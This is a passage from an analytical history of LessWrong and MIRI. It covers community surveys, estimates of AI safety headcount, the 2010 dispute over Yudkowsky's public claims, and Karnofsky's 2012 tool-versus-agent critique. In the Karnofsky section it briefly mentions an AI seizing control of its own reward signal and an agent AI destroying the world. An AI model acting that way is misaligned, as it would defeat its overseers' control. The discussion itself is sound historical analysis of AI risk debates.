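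The respondents' make-up changed much less than their number. They have always been overwhelmingly male. In 2011 women made up 8.4%, triple their share in 2009, and in 2024 the share who gave their sex at birth as female was again 8.4%. About 70% of the 2024 respondents had at least a bachelor's degree, and 58% worked in or studied computing, including 15% in AI. The survey had no question about whether that 15% were making AI safer or more powerful. The difference matters for judging the recruitment plan, because an essay that convinces programmers that superhuman AI is possible may also convince them to build it.

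Survey respondents have got older. About 60% were in their twenties in 2011, compared with 43% in 2023, and the median age in 2024 was 31. *2022 Survey Results* says that LessWrong was probably a community that people "find and age out of", though teenagers and students were still arriving.

The 2023 survey had more questions about when advanced AI would arrive than about its dangers. The median respondent expected AI to match human experts at intellectual tasks by 2030 and the singularity to come by 2040. Respondents also rated, on a scale from 1 to 10, whether it had been good for the world that LessWrong had become so heavily devoted to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. The average answer was 6.7, and a fifth chose 4 or lower. Respondents often named "AI content" as the best thing about the site, and often as the worst. So even among people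 loyal enough to fill in a very long questionnaire, a fair number had come for the material on reasoning and would have liked more of it.

### Who is missing

The surveys miss readers who disliked Yudkowsky's manner or the other users and left, so they can't show what share of its visitors LessWrong kept. The 2013 survey would look the same whether the 400 people who came through the novel were one in ten of its readers or one in a thousand.

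In 2023, the people who stayed rated their likelihood of recommending the site to a friend or colleague at an average of 6.1 out of 10, which is lukewarm for a group of volunteers. Their complaints included arrogance, an echo chamber, and posts that intimidated newcomers. It is reasonable to guess that people who left felt the same more strongly, but they may have left for other reasons, such as boredom or a new job.

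Respondents also choose which questions to answer. The average IQ reported in 2024 was 137, and outsiders sometimes mock figures like this. But only 66 of the 279 respondents gave a score, and people with high scores have more reason to remember them.

Following the same people over time would help. The effective altruism movement's survey can track respondents who give an email address or log in, which became useful when the number of responses fell by about 40% between 2022 and 2024. One reader suspected that left-wing members had quit after the movement's scandals, and data from repeat respondents allow at least a partial check on such theories. Even this method misses anyone who left before their first survey, which probably includes most of the people LessWrong put off.

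### Counting the field

The most widely repeated estimate is that AI safety had about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. *Field Building Analysis*, a page on a machine-written wiki, combines the 2025 total with growth of "21-30% since 2020". These figures are inconsistent. At 30% a year, 400 workers would become about 880 after three years. Reaching 1,100 would take growth of about 40% a year.

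Both headcounts are the work of one analyst, who listed every organisation he could find and estimated how many people at each worked full-time on AI safety. He relied mainly on staff pages, LinkedIn and publications, and finished with what he called an intuitive guess. His rounded totals imply these growth rates:

| | 2022 | 2025 | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 | 26% |
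| Governance, policy and other work | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

The 21% and 30% come from a different calculation. The analyst wanted a curve going back to 2010 but had no headcounts for most of those years, so he assumed that each organisation had always been the size it was in 2025. Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers appear in the total for 2010, when the company was founded. This inflates the early totals and makes growth look slower than it was. The resulting curve for technical staff rises by 21% a year. In 2022 he had instead assumed that each organisation grew steadily from nothing, which gave 28%. The 30% for non-technical staff is even odder, because he fitted a straight line to those numbers, which has no constant percentage growth rate.

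The 40% is also too high because he counted more broadly the second time. His 2025 table has about 240 technical staff at organisations founded in 2023 or later and about 400 at organisations that already existed in 2022, when he had counted only 300. If none of the older organisations grew, technical staff increased by about 15% a year between 2022 and 2025. The true rate was probably between that and the 26% in the table.

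The broader criteria for inclusion affect the governance and policy count even more. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, for example, went from 4 people in the first count to 25 in the second. One of its staff replied that only about a quarter of the 25 did work relevant to the risks from advanced AI. Others thought the total was too low. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI said that his group had about 18 technical staff, not 10, and that the list left out many Chinese groups and academics who don't use the label "AI safety".

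There does not seem to be a comparable total for 2026. The person who reviewed the field's hiring needs that April could not find a reliable one. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) found about 373 safety staff at just four AI companies, or 3.4% of their employees, including roughly 200 at OpenAI. The 2025 table lists 15 technical researchers and 10 people in governance at OpenAI. Hiring over a few months cannot plausibly explain most of this eightfold difference, so the two counts must be based on quite different definitions of safety work.

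Narrower definitions produce much smaller numbers. *PSA*, a post from June 2026, argued that almost nobody was working directly on aligning a superintelligent AI, although much of the field hopes to contribute to that indirectly. One person who counted work on aligning existing systems put the number doing "direct alignment work" at a few hundred.

### What caused the growth

According to the 2025 reconstruction, the field grew slowly until about 2020 and quickly afterwards. This timing fits a delayed effect of early recruitment about as well as it fits the arrival of impressive language models. By 2020 LessWrong was well past its peak and the novel had been finished for five years, but the novel's recruits were disproportionately students, and a student of 2012 might well not become a senior researcher until the 2020s.

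British, European and American government bodies set up since 2023 employed about 135 of the 1,100 people in the 2025 count. Governments created these bodies because AI had become powerful and politically important, and would probably have done so without Yudkowsky's novel. The movement may still have influenced whom they hired, but a headcount can't show how many of their staff first heard of the problem from LessWrong or a friend who read it.

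Persuasion also no longer seems to be the main constraint, because the fellowships are so selective. When a programme turns away 97 of every 100 applicants, convincing one more person to apply usually changes who gets a place rather than how many people enter the field. The field is short of experienced researchers to supervise newcomers, and of people to assess grants and run organisations. Some programmes leave places empty because too few applicants meet their standard, so an exceptional recruit can still add to the total. In 2009, by contrast, the Institute had a handful of staff and almost nobody else was doing the work, so a single capable recruit could make a visible difference.

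Money is harder to separate from recruitment, because some of the "new money" was itself a product of the early recruitment. Probably well over half of the philanthropic funding for AI safety comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose founders first took notice of the Institute because GiveWell's followers asked about it. The two communities shared donors as well as readers. In a survey of effective altruists about their giving in 2013, MIRI received the fourth-largest total of any charity.

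Most likely, recruitment through the essays and the novel largely determined who was available to start and staff the first organisations, while better AI and larger budgets explain most of the increase in numbers since 2020. Asking a random sample of people now working in AI safety how they first came to it would test this much better than any of these surveys or headcounts.

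## The 2010 dispute over Yudkowsky's public claims

LessWrong's surveys couldn't count the people who read Yudkowsky and left unimpressed. In August 2010, multifoliaterose, a LessWrong member and graduate student in pure mathematics, argued that these people mattered so much that Yudkowsky was making human extinction more likely. His post, *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, describes a messenger effect, in which an audience's opinion of a speaker changes its opinion of the cause they speak for.

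He agreed with most of LessWrong that governments and universities neglected existential risk, and he wanted more people to think about it. But he complained that Yudkowsky, the best-known person asking them to do so, was putting them off.

### From an odd remark to a boycott

He argued that talking about existential risk helps only if the audience finds the speaker credible. He drew on Scott Alexander, then writing on LessWrong as Yvain, who had compared the brain to a website that keeps a running score for everything. Someone allergic to cats takes a few points off "cats", and someone who hears a witty remark by Richard Dawkins adds a few to "atheism". On this model, a listener who finds one of Yudkowsky's claims incredible takes points off Yudkowsky and, if they know he campaigns against existential risk, off that subject too. This happens even if the claim is true, and it leaves the listener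 less willing to consider existential risk than someone who has never heard of Yudkowsky.

He thought two things made the damage worse. Listeners react more strongly when they suspect that a speaker wants status or wants to feel important. The reaction also spreads, because people who have never read Yudkowsky may avoid a topic their colleagues laugh at.

multifoliaterose's main example was a video in which Yudkowsky said what would happen if a meteorite hit him. Michael Vassar, the Institute's president, would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety". A colleague, Marcello Herreshoff, would be responsible for recognising another Eliezer Yudkowsky if one turned up, but for now Yudkowsky knew of nobody else who could take his place. Yudkowsky was describing the kind of plan that any small organisation dependent on one person should have, but multifoliaterose thought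 that listeners would easily take the remark as a claim that Yudkowsky's work was worth more to humanity than almost anyone else's. Even if that was true, they had no way to check it, so they would fall back on their suspicion of people who talk like this.

He concluded that Yudkowsky had increased existential risk by saying such things, and that giving money to the Institute probably did more harm than good. He advised donors to withhold their money and tell the Institute they would give if, and only if, it required its staff to be much more careful about claims that people find incredible. He said he admired Yudkowsky, and he blamed the problem on social naivety.

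The step from harmful remarks to harmful donations needs more support than the earlier steps. A donation does net harm only if it pays for more such remarks, or if the remarks outweigh everything else the Institute does with the money. Yudkowsky could blog for free and would presumably have continued whatever the Institute's income. In an earlier comment, multifoliaterose had argued that the Institute's research was worth almost nothing compared with its publicity. That would supply the missing support, but a donor who valued the research had no reason to agree. The advice to attach conditions to donations is easier to defend, because a donor can reasonably press a charity to improve even if they think it does good overall.

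### Evidence from acquaintances

His evidence came entirely from people he knew. In graduate school he had met many clever people who he wished would take existential risk more seriously, and he reported that most of those who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find him credible. In the earlier comment he had gone further, saying that most people he had met outside LessWrong who knew of the Institute thought it was full of crazy people. Some who held this view had science doctorates from leading universities. When a reader asked for details, he said he had never encountered hatred of Yudkowsky but regularly heard people ridicule him.

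Other readers offered their own anecdotes. One knew several very smart people, though fewer than ten, who read Yudkowsky's writing on AI as entertainment. The reader who had asked for details had rarely seen a negative reaction, and never in person. Another had become interested in AI risk because Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning were so clear, and was then willing to hear him out on stranger subjects. The critic accepted that such people existed but said his claim was about the average.

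The meteorite remark was not a very good example. A reader pointed out that the video had only about 500 YouTube views, most of them probably from people who already liked Yudkowsky. The critic agreed. He had chosen the remark because it was so concrete, and he thought milder remarks of the same kind had reached more people.

Even if his friends were typical, their ridicule doesn't show what caused it. Someone who had seen Yudkowsky mocked online thought people were laughing at the subjects, such as thinking machines and freezing the dead for later revival, or at his lack of a doctorate. If so, a more modest tone would have gained him very little. Finding out would have required comparing people who heard the case from Yudkowsky with similar people who heard it from somebody else, and nobody in the dispute had a poll or an experiment to cite.

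Participants in the dispute had a rough comparison in Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. Several mentioned its excellent reputation, although Bostrom shared many of Yudkowsky's worries and had invited him to write two chapters of a book on global catastrophes. So working on the subject was not enough to make an organisation look ridiculous. But Bostrom also had a doctorate, a post at Oxford and a drier way of writing, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference in reputation came from Yudkowsky's claims about himself and how much came from his lack of those advantages.

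The most useful testimony came from a newcomer who called the post, if anything, an understatement. This reader was open to unorthodox views, had read much of the Sequences, and had come to think that people should take technological risks far more seriously, but kept running into what looked like signs of a crank. The worst was a recent quarrel over a post that Yudkowsky had deleted. The newcomer was both persuaded and put off, which the model of a single running score doesn't capture very well, since someone can accept an argument and still not want colleagues to know where it came from. Others in the thread tested LessWrong against published checklists for cults.

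### Weighing recruits against losses

Many of the replies were really about how many useful people Yudkowsky was losing and how much each would have been worth. A sum with invented figures makes the disagreements easier to see. Suppose 1,000 people read him. Twenty become supporters, 400 come away less willing to think about existential risk, and the other 580 don't change. Write R for the good that one recruit does and L for the loss when one person is put off. The writing does more good than harm if

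20 × R > 400 × L, which means R > 20 × L

A recruit therefore has to be worth more than twenty times the loss per person put off. Now suppose that only one in ten of the 400 would ever have helped. Losing the other 360 costs nothing, and the condition becomes

20 × R > 40 × L, which means R > 2 × L

The same number of people dislike what they read, but gaining a recruit now only has to help more than twice as much as losing a would-be helper hurts. Nobody in 2010 had real figures for any of these quantities.

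Vassar's view, as multifoliaterose understood it from their correspondence, was that people who let such remarks deter them were too irrational to be much use. In the calculation, this would mean that far fewer than one in ten of the 400 would have helped. Multifoliaterose warned that he might have misunderstood and invited Vassar to state his position publicly. If he had it right, the view is hard to accept. Busy people, including those who reason very carefully about their own work, dismiss most odd claims from strangers within seconds because they would otherwise get little done. One participant added that many people with money or power aren't especially rational, and that an extra hundred million dollars for reducing existential risk would help even if much of it went to the less likely dangers.

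Another reply, evidently by Yudkowsky judging by the answers it got, emphasized R. He preferred a few really good rationalists as allies to a lot of mediocre ones who liked the ideas and did nothing, and he asked readers to think of him as concerned with the top 5%. He still cared how fast the ideas spread, because that affected the size of the population from which the 5% would come. This concession matters because a remark that drives away half the audience will also drive away some of the top 5%, unless the best people are much harder to offend. One participant thought that he alienated even really good rationalists more often than he needed to.

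Others asked who would pay for the work and pass the laws if the Institute ignored everyone else. One asked how much of the Institute's income came from people Yudkowsky would call mediocre. Another pointed out that in a democracy the remaining 95% choose the government. A third expected nothing from the US Congress anyway, since its members had dismissed prediction markets as "terror markets".

A newcomer to the subject made a cleverer case for being divisive. When an organisation is raising money, people who think it is mad and people who have never heard of it both give nothing. If strange claims make a few people love the Institute and many despise it, the Institute can still raise more money. This argument sets L at zero, which is reasonable for small donors but much less reasonable for the people another participant listed in reply, including officials at funding agencies, legislators,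 technology investors and bright students choosing a career. An official who thinks a subject is ridiculous can also turn down other people's grants, so the loss extends beyond that official's own help.

Carl Shulman, a visiting fellow at the Institute, thought that it had done some damage to the cause's image but that its overall effect was positive. That is how multifoliaterose summarised him, and he called it a matter on which reasonable people could disagree. In the sum, Shulman was saying that the recruits were worth more than the losses. But that doesn't settle whether Yudkowsky should have spoken differently. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a more careful version of the same writing would have recruited 15 people and put off 100, of whom ten would have helped. The blunter version is better only if

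20 × R − 40 × L > 15 × R − 10 × L, which means R > 6 × L

If gaining a recruit matters four times as much as losing a would-be helper, the blunt version does more good than harm, but the careful version is better still. The critic made much the same point without numbers when he said that withholding money until the Institute changed would be the better strategy even if Shulman was right.

### Candour against tact

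Some of the replies don't depend on how readers reacted. Vladimir_Nesov, another LessWrong member, argued that people can't change how confident they are, only how confident they appear, and that changing the appearance is equivalent to lying. On this view, Yudkowsky should have kept sounding sure of himself even if doing so lost the cause hundreds of supporters.

In October, multifoliaterose answered in *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure* that a speaker can honestly choose the order in which to say things. A speaker who gives the reasons before the conclusion sounds less certain than one who opens with the conclusion, even though both say the same thing. This seems right and is good advice for an essay, but it helps less in an interview, where the other person chooses the questions.

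A participant had already raised that difficulty. Even if Yudkowsky had never made any claim about his own importance, he was asking rationalists for money, and one of them would eventually ask whether the Institute's work was worth more to humanity than what everybody else was doing. The participant argued that Yudkowsky could hardly refuse to answer because he lacked the evidence to convince a typical smart person. The critic replied that organisations normally keep some information for people who ask, which only partly answers the question. He gave a better answer when he said that the best place for the next donation need not be where the most valuable work is being done. The critic thought that some politicians mattered more than all the researchers on existential risk put together, but also that existential risk was the cause that could make the best use of extra money. On this view,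 Yudkowsky could have asked for donations in good conscience without ranking himself against the rest of humanity.

The critic also thought that Yudkowsky's claims were wrong and that more modest ones would have been more accurate, so he saw little conflict between tact and honesty. His second post, *Other Existential Risks*, said that nobody at the Institute had explained in detail why people should expect a runaway superhuman intelligence so soon, so he saw no compelling reason on those grounds to focus on AI over other dangers. A third, *The Importance of Self-Doubt*, was about Yudkowsky personally. It said that nobody could have good reason to believe themselves the most important person in history before visibly changing humanity's fate, and that anyone who did believe it had delusions of grandeur.

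Yudkowsky objected to treating any conclusion as forbidden. If a belief about one's own importance follows from facts about how dangerous AI is and how few people are working on it, he argued, critics should examine those facts rather than declare the belief unhealthy and reason backwards from there. He also asked whether anyone was allowed to believe that they were saving the world. This is a good reply to an armchair diagnosis, but it doesn't answer the complaint about public relations, which would stand even if the meteorite remark were entirely true. Another participant suggested that someone could sanely think they might turn out to be the critical person on a project, and that the trouble starts when they think nobody else could be.

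One person who valued Yudkowsky's frankness had watched his video debates on Bloggingheads. At first this viewer was nervous whenever a difficult question came up, expecting Yudkowsky to back-pedal, but he answered directly and, to this viewer, sounded reasonable. The viewer would have stopped listening if Yudkowsky had pretended to hold a more acceptable position, because people notice insincerity and resent it. Yudkowsky seems to have been delighted that somebody had noticed his directness.

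Unlike Nesov's objection, this one is about consequences. It holds that evasion loses more listeners than strangeness does, which could be tested by counting listeners. The viewer had kept watching, so the story provides little evidence about those who heard an odd answer and switched off. It does show that tact can also put people off, which the critic's original post had barely considered. How much it does so probably depends on the audience. One programmer reported that nontechnical colleagues found his or her many "maybes" irritating and took confidence as a sign of character. Such listeners might have liked the certainty that put off the critic's fellow mathematicians.

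### The critic's own public relations

The dispute then did to multifoliaterose roughly what he said Yudkowsky had done to the cause. He told Yudkowsky that he put his chance of playing a critical part in a successful Friendly AI project at less than one in a billion. Yudkowsky wished that the rules of argument allowed him to declare that his opponent had blown himself up. Another participant, who found it ironic that a critic of overconfidence should give such a figure, made a rough estimate that came out at no less than one in 10,000. Even someone who gave that estimate only a 10% chance of being sound, and the critic's figure 90%, should arrive at about

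0.9 × 1/1,000,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/10,000 ≈ 1/100,000

This is about 10,000 times higher than the critic's number. To keep his estimate of one in a billion, he would have had to be almost certain that every more hopeful estimate was wrong.

By the beginning of October he had decided that his posts were themselves a failure of public relations, and he listed eight mistakes. He had begun posting during the Singularity Summit, when the Institute's staff were too busy to answer. One reader at the time couldn't decide whether attacking the Institute's publicity during its biggest public event was "very ironic or very Machiavellian". He said another member's post had prompted him to start then, but accepted that the timing looked hostile. He had criticized without praising anything. He had lost his temper over the first replies, assumed bad faith, and written two more posts partly to vent. He had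 also taken his personal criticism of Yudkowsky too far before trying anything gentler.

Two of the critic's other mistakes came from what he had left unsaid. His last post in the series complained that the Institute was not transparent or accountable. Alexander couldn't see why he had singled it out, since GiveWell was almost the only charity that published a list of its mistakes. Alexander also thought that nobody could measure this kind of research by results so early, just as nobody could have judged the Manhattan Project by "cities destroyed per year" while it was still developing the first atomic bombs. The critic had been assuming, as GiveWell did, that a charity achieves little until it shows otherwise, but he hadn't told his readers. He had also recommended two health charities over the Institute to donors who cared most about humanity's long-term future. Readers wondered why he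 hadn't suggested the Future of Humanity Institute, and some concluded that he opposed all existential-risk charities.

He had also expressed an extreme view before giving his reasons. He now explained that the one-in-a-billion figure referred to Yudkowsky building a Friendly AI with a dozen or fewer colleagues and no outside help. It didn't cover Yudkowsky's advocacy or networking, which he said might be positive and highly significant. This was a considerable concession, since he had begun by arguing that Yudkowsky's publicity did more harm than good.

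The mistake that mattered most for his argument was not showing his drafts to anyone who supported the Institute. He later talked at length with Shulman and found that he had held "crucial misconceptions" about some of its activities. It was doing things he considered valuable but hadn't known about, and he had misread some of its policies in ways that made them look worse. A donor and former visiting fellow had meanwhile written that people at the Institute spent a lot of time discussing how to avoid sounding like a doomsday group, and would probably agree that it had public relations problems. So Vassar's reported indifference to people who were put off was probably not the general view there.

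On 24 February 2014 he added a note at the top of the original post, saying he had based it on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the Institute. He still thought his concerns were legitimate, but less important relative to everything else than he had believed, and he said they did not apply to MIRI as it then was. The correction mainly affects his advice to donors, which depended on what the Institute was doing with its money. It affects the argument about credibility much less, because the mathematicians who laughed at Yudkowsky knew even less about the Institute's work than the post's writer did, and had judged the cause by what they had heard of its spokesman.

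## The 2012 reviews of the Singularity Institute and the turn to academic allies

In January 2012 the Singularity Institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, took up the complaint about boastful claims. Two months into the job, he had written on LessWrong about how rationality had improved his life, and some readers thought he was showing off. He decided this was part of a wider problem and asked readers for the worst examples of the Institute's arrogance. He also asked whether there were subjects on which it wasn't arrogant enough.

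Muehlhauser quoted a friend who said that Caltech undergraduates and academic mathematicians have a taboo against advertising their own ability. The friend had put off donating until meeting someone from the Institute, partly because Yudkowsky seemed to claim world-class mathematical talent but had published almost nothing technical. Muehlhauser had also boasted that everyone at the Institute's discussions knew an "insane amount" of science. The friend thought this might be true by the general public's standards but not by scientists' standards.

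Yudkowsky challenged readers to find anywhere he had called himself a mathematical genius. Someone asked around and couldn't find an example, so the friend may have been reacting to Yudkowsky's reputation rather than anything he had said. Yudkowsky suspected that many critics were instinctively alarmed by people attempting things above their social status, and came up with reasons afterwards. One reader, who wanted him to carry on, replied that acting above your station is a pretty good working definition of arrogance. Another quoted an essay in which Yudkowsky described leaving an AI conference early because the ordinary researchers seemed so far below the field's big names. Muehlhauser asked whether such statements were false, and readers pointed out that they could be true and still put people off.

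### Accomplishments that impressed insiders

Muehlhauser cited some accomplishments in reply. He said that Yudkowsky's 2001 paper on friendly AI was ahead of its time, that the Sequences were "simply awesome", and that *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* was the most popular Harry Potter fan fiction. He also thought two hours of conversation with Carl Shulman, by then a researcher at the Institute, would dispel most people's doubts about its brainpower.

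One participant assessed the list as an outsider might. He or she said the paper was eleven years old, its author considered it obsolete, and no mainstream field had adopted it. In this view, the Sequences were esoteric blog posts that some people liked, the novel had no obvious connection with saving the world, and Shulman was evidence that the Institute employed someone clever. Another reader had found the novel very useful for getting people his age to listen, but only if they had read it.

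Most of the practical advice was to publish, and several people wanted formal mathematical results. A reader who had been to graduate school in physics said that researchers treat immodesty as a sign of a crank. One sceptic doubted that the people demanding papers would act any differently if they got them. A long-standing donor replied that the lack of papers was a main reason they wondered whether to keep giving. Someone else wanted "credible grown-ups", meaning established experts over forty, because the staff were mostly in their early thirties and the visiting fellows in their twenties.

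These reactions came from people who still read LessWrong, many of them in or near universities. The critic who had started the 2010 dispute joined the discussion and conceded that he had generalised too far from academics' unusually strong norm of modesty. Other outsiders were more tolerant. Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview by a science journalist, finds "the arrogance of the autodidact" in Yudkowsky's writing and counts it as part of his charm. But a journalist looking for an entertaining subject has different reasons to care about arrogance than a mathematician deciding whether to be seen with Yudkowsky.

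### Karnofsky's case against the theory

That May, Holden Karnofsky explained why GiveWell would not recommend the Institute. He had read most of the Sequences, interviewed the staff and debated the subject with Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who supported the Institute. He used only public information and showed Muehlhauser a draft. Others who commented on it included Cari Tuna, whose foundation later became Karnofsky's main funder, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

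The Institute wanted a mathematical theory of how to give a superhuman AI a "Friendly" utility function, a formal statement of what the machine should maximise that fits what people want. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) put the chance of disaster above 90% if anyone switched the machine on, even if the Institute had such a theory and 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the proof. Even cryptographers, with decades of practice, regularly prove a system secure and then discover an error in the proof or in their definition of security. He argued that complex plans tend to fail without feedback, and this one allowed no trial run.

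He thought the Institute had overlooked a safer design. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky called a program like this a tool and distinguished it from an agent:

- A tool calculates which action would best achieve a goal, given the data it has, and then shows the user the action and the reasons for it.
- An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action.

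If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can build a tool that only calculates. People could then use a very intelligent tool of this kind to work out how to make an agent safe, and test the answer.

Karnofsky also thought the Institute's scenario depended on too many specific assumptions. Ordinary software might change the world so much before any superhuman AI arrived that theories from 2012 would be useless, like an attempt to design Facebook before the internet. He put the chance above 90% that the distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless. So he expected the Institute's research to have no effect or, if it had one, to make extinction more likely by encouraging people to build agents. He admitted he had no tight argument for his pessimism about Friendly AI, and both percentages are best read as statements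 of how strongly he felt.

Yudkowsky replied in June and Muehlhauser in July. *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (Muehlhauser 2012) reports Yudkowsky's argument that tools have hidden dangers of their own and need the same specialists. These specialists can tell from the mathematics of an AI design what it would do in the real world, for instance that it would try to seize control of its own reward signal. Yudkowsky also thought Karnofsky underestimated how many "obvious" solutions the Institute had to answer. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wanted to merge people with machines, others had their own proposals, and almost nobody had suggested tools.

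Muehlhauser added that Karnofsky's worry about Friendly AI mattered little unless tool AI was safer. He reasoned that a Friendly AI plan that fails nine times in ten is still better than building an AI without a theory of Friendliness, which the Institute considered almost certain to be fatal. He also argued that somebody will build an agent AI because agents are more powerful than tools, so even if six careful teams might stick to tools, a seventh could still destroy the world.

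Karnofsky had anticipated this last argument. He thought a programmer greedy enough to release an untested agent would also ignore theories of friendliness, so the remedy was security rather than mathematics. That is a good point against the Institute's research plan, but it also makes the tool proposal less reassuring. Later events partly supported both sides. The chatbots of the early 2020s were closer to Karnofsky's tools than to machines maximising a utility function, but companies then turned them into agents because agents are more useful.

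### Karnofsky's doubts about the organisation

The rest of the review concerned the Institute itself, and much of it would have applied even if the theory had been correct. Karnofsky thought that claims this important, if well argued, should have attracted better endorsements. Supporters pointed him to Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, but he had found no statement from either endorsing the Institute's specific views, and he gathered from their talks at the Singularity Summit that both men disagreed with those views.

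Karnofsky was also bothered that staff and supporters believed they were unusually rational. He enjoyed the Sequences and disagreed with little in them, but he compared them to a series of good essays on what makes a basketball player great, which wouldn't prove that the writer could play. As evidence, he wanted to see successful businesses, prestigious awards, clear innovations, or wealth and power. Without it, he feared that the Institute would blame rejection on its critics' inferior reasoning, and would hire and listen to people who already agreed with it.

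Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher whose work the Institute had once funded, had made a similar complaint in January. In Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, he said that ordinary scientific reasoning has an excellent record, but that the formal kind Muehlhauser recommended, based on probability theory and the psychology of bias, has little or no record of success. He also thought that people at LessWrong meetups were practising what they were already good at and neglecting empathy and social intuition, and he compared them to a weightlifter who can't read but spends all his time in the gym. Muehlhauser agreed that many of them should work on their social skills. He defended the formal methods as an ideal that science succeeds by approximating, but this doesn't show that studying the ideal makes anyone more successful.

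Karnofsky found that most of the Institute's effort went into blog posts, rationality training and popular books rather than theory. A theft in 2009 had cost it more than a fifth of that year's budget. He considered existential risk a promising cause, but he advised donors who cared about it to put their money in a fund reserved for it and wait for a better organisation. He thought withholding donations would probably serve the Institute's mission better than giving.

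### Muehlhauser's concessions

Muehlhauser had told Karnofsky before publication that the complaints were either correct, especially those about the Institute's past competence, or wrong but not yet answered in clear writing. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* he agreed that the Institute's arguments were often vague. He cited a writer who had tried to summarise Yudkowsky's side of the debate with Hanson and, even after guessing at the missing steps, ended up with very little. Muehlhauser also accepted that the Institute lacked impressive endorsements, and said it hadn't tried very hard to get them. The one exception he noted was the leading AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which had several pages on AI risk and discussed Yudkowsky's work.

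He conceded about half the charge about rationality. He thought that the staff were more rational than most people but had often overestimated by how much, and that the leaders had been "pretty irrational" about running an organisation. He rejected wealth and prizes as tests of rationality, because psychologists find that it predicts success in life only weakly. This is a fair reply, but it leaves outsiders with no way to check whether the staff were more rational than most. They had good reason to ask for one, because the Institute was citing its supposed skill at reasoning as grounds for trusting its judgement on a question whose answer nobody could yet check.

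In the comments under Karnofsky's review, Yudkowsky remarked that the Institute's recent improvements would have been impossible without more money. Muehlhauser disagreed, writing that many of them had cost almost nothing and came from a beginner's guide to running non-profits. When he telephoned the Institute's advisers after becoming director, most said that nobody there had ever asked them for advice. He blamed the eleven-year delay on "a gap in general rationality" rather than a lack of money. Yudkowsky explained that he had known he couldn't run the organisation himself, and that donations had kept it going until it found someone who could. He had read the beginner's guide in 2000. After they talked, Muehlhauser decided that some of the mistakes he had thought Yudkowsky could have avoided were harder to foresee than he had realised.

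One reader declared their love for the Institute because its staff could say these things openly. Another asked why anyone should now believe an organisation that had claimed extraordinary rationality while behaving like this. People with experience of small charities found the mistakes normal. Someone else raised a more damaging possibility, that the Institute disagreed with mainstream AI researchers because it had ignored the basics of their field, just as it had ignored the standard advice on management.

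LessWrong's users have given the review 323 points, compared with 152 for Yudkowsky's answer and 71 for Muehlhauser's. Later visitors cast some of those votes, and users can upvote a post because it is clearly written as well as because they agree with it. Even so, the site's norm of welcoming criticism worked much better here than it had in 2010. Karnofsky had prepared more carefully than the earlier critic. He also ran a respected charity evaluator and might one day direct donations to the Institute, which no doubt helped him get a hearing.

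### Management, papers and a new name

Muehlhauser had begun reforming the Institute before the review appeared. He said in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* that he had spent over a hundred hours on its first strategic plan as an intern. Hours after his appointment, he invited LessWrong's users to question him. By May 2012 he could list a working donor database, monthly progress reports, regular meetings with staff, and three or four people checking the bank accounts. He expected more peer-reviewed papers that year than in all previous years combined. He said this only brought the Institute up to a "basic" level.

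The dates make it hard to credit the review with most of these changes. But Karnofsky had raised some of the same complaints with staff in February 2011, so his influence may have begun before Muehlhauser arrived.

Academic publication required a different way of writing. One participant recalled that the Institute had scored its visiting fellows largely on their LessWrong karma and conference papers. Muehlhauser now paid a philosopher, Rachael Briggs, to explain Yudkowsky's theory of decision-making in terms philosophers would recognise. He also wrote *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a chapter in an academic volume, with Anna Salamon. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) open it by saying that people "may" create human-level AI this century and that far more capable systems may soon follow, which is much more tentative than the Institute's founding plan. The academic format made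 the argument easier to cite but did not fill in its missing steps. Karnofsky had seen the chapter and was unconvinced, because it took for granted that an advanced AI would be an agent.

The Institute renamed itself MIRI so that people would stop confusing it with Singularity University, which had bought the Summit. Muehlhauser admitted that the old name had also encouraged the common misconception that the case for worrying about AI depended on a sudden leap to superintelligence. He thought the case required only that machines would eventually do most tasks and would not necessarily do what people want.

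Moving the workshops to CFAR addressed Karnofsky's complaint that staff worked on things unrelated to their goal, and it let people learn about reasoning without supporting an AI organisation. The separation did not last well. The two groups shared founders and an office, and in December 2016 CFAR announced that it would focus on helping people who might work on AI safety.

### Academics take over the public case

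Muehlhauser thought Bostrom's institute at Oxford could bring credibility, while the Singularity Institute could do odd but effective things, such as recruiting mathematicians through a Harry Potter story. Bostrom similarly said it helped to have one platform inside academia and one outside. The Singularity Institute had already reached a few professors, including the philosopher David Chalmers, who spoke at a Summit and published a long paper on the singularity in 2010. But Muehlhauser acknowledged that the Institute had gained some bad reputation, which a new organisation could start without.

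Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014. Many of its arguments had been familiar on LessWrong for years, and Bostrom credited Yudkowsky for several. He presented them with far more caveats, and readers could follow them without joining a community or reading a million words of blog posts. Elon Musk recommended the book that August and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

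In January 2015 a new organisation, the Future of Life Institute, gathered AI researchers, economists and others at a private conference in Puerto Rico. Its founders included Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark. The open letter that accompanied the conference called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and did not mention extinction. Thousands of people signed, including the heads of leading laboratories, and Musk gave $10 million for research grants. The signatures are weak evidence that researchers had accepted Yudkowsky's argument, since Yann LeCun, who then ran AI research at Facebook and has consistently dismissed fears of a machine takeover, also signed. But the letter made it respectable to apply for money to work on the problem.

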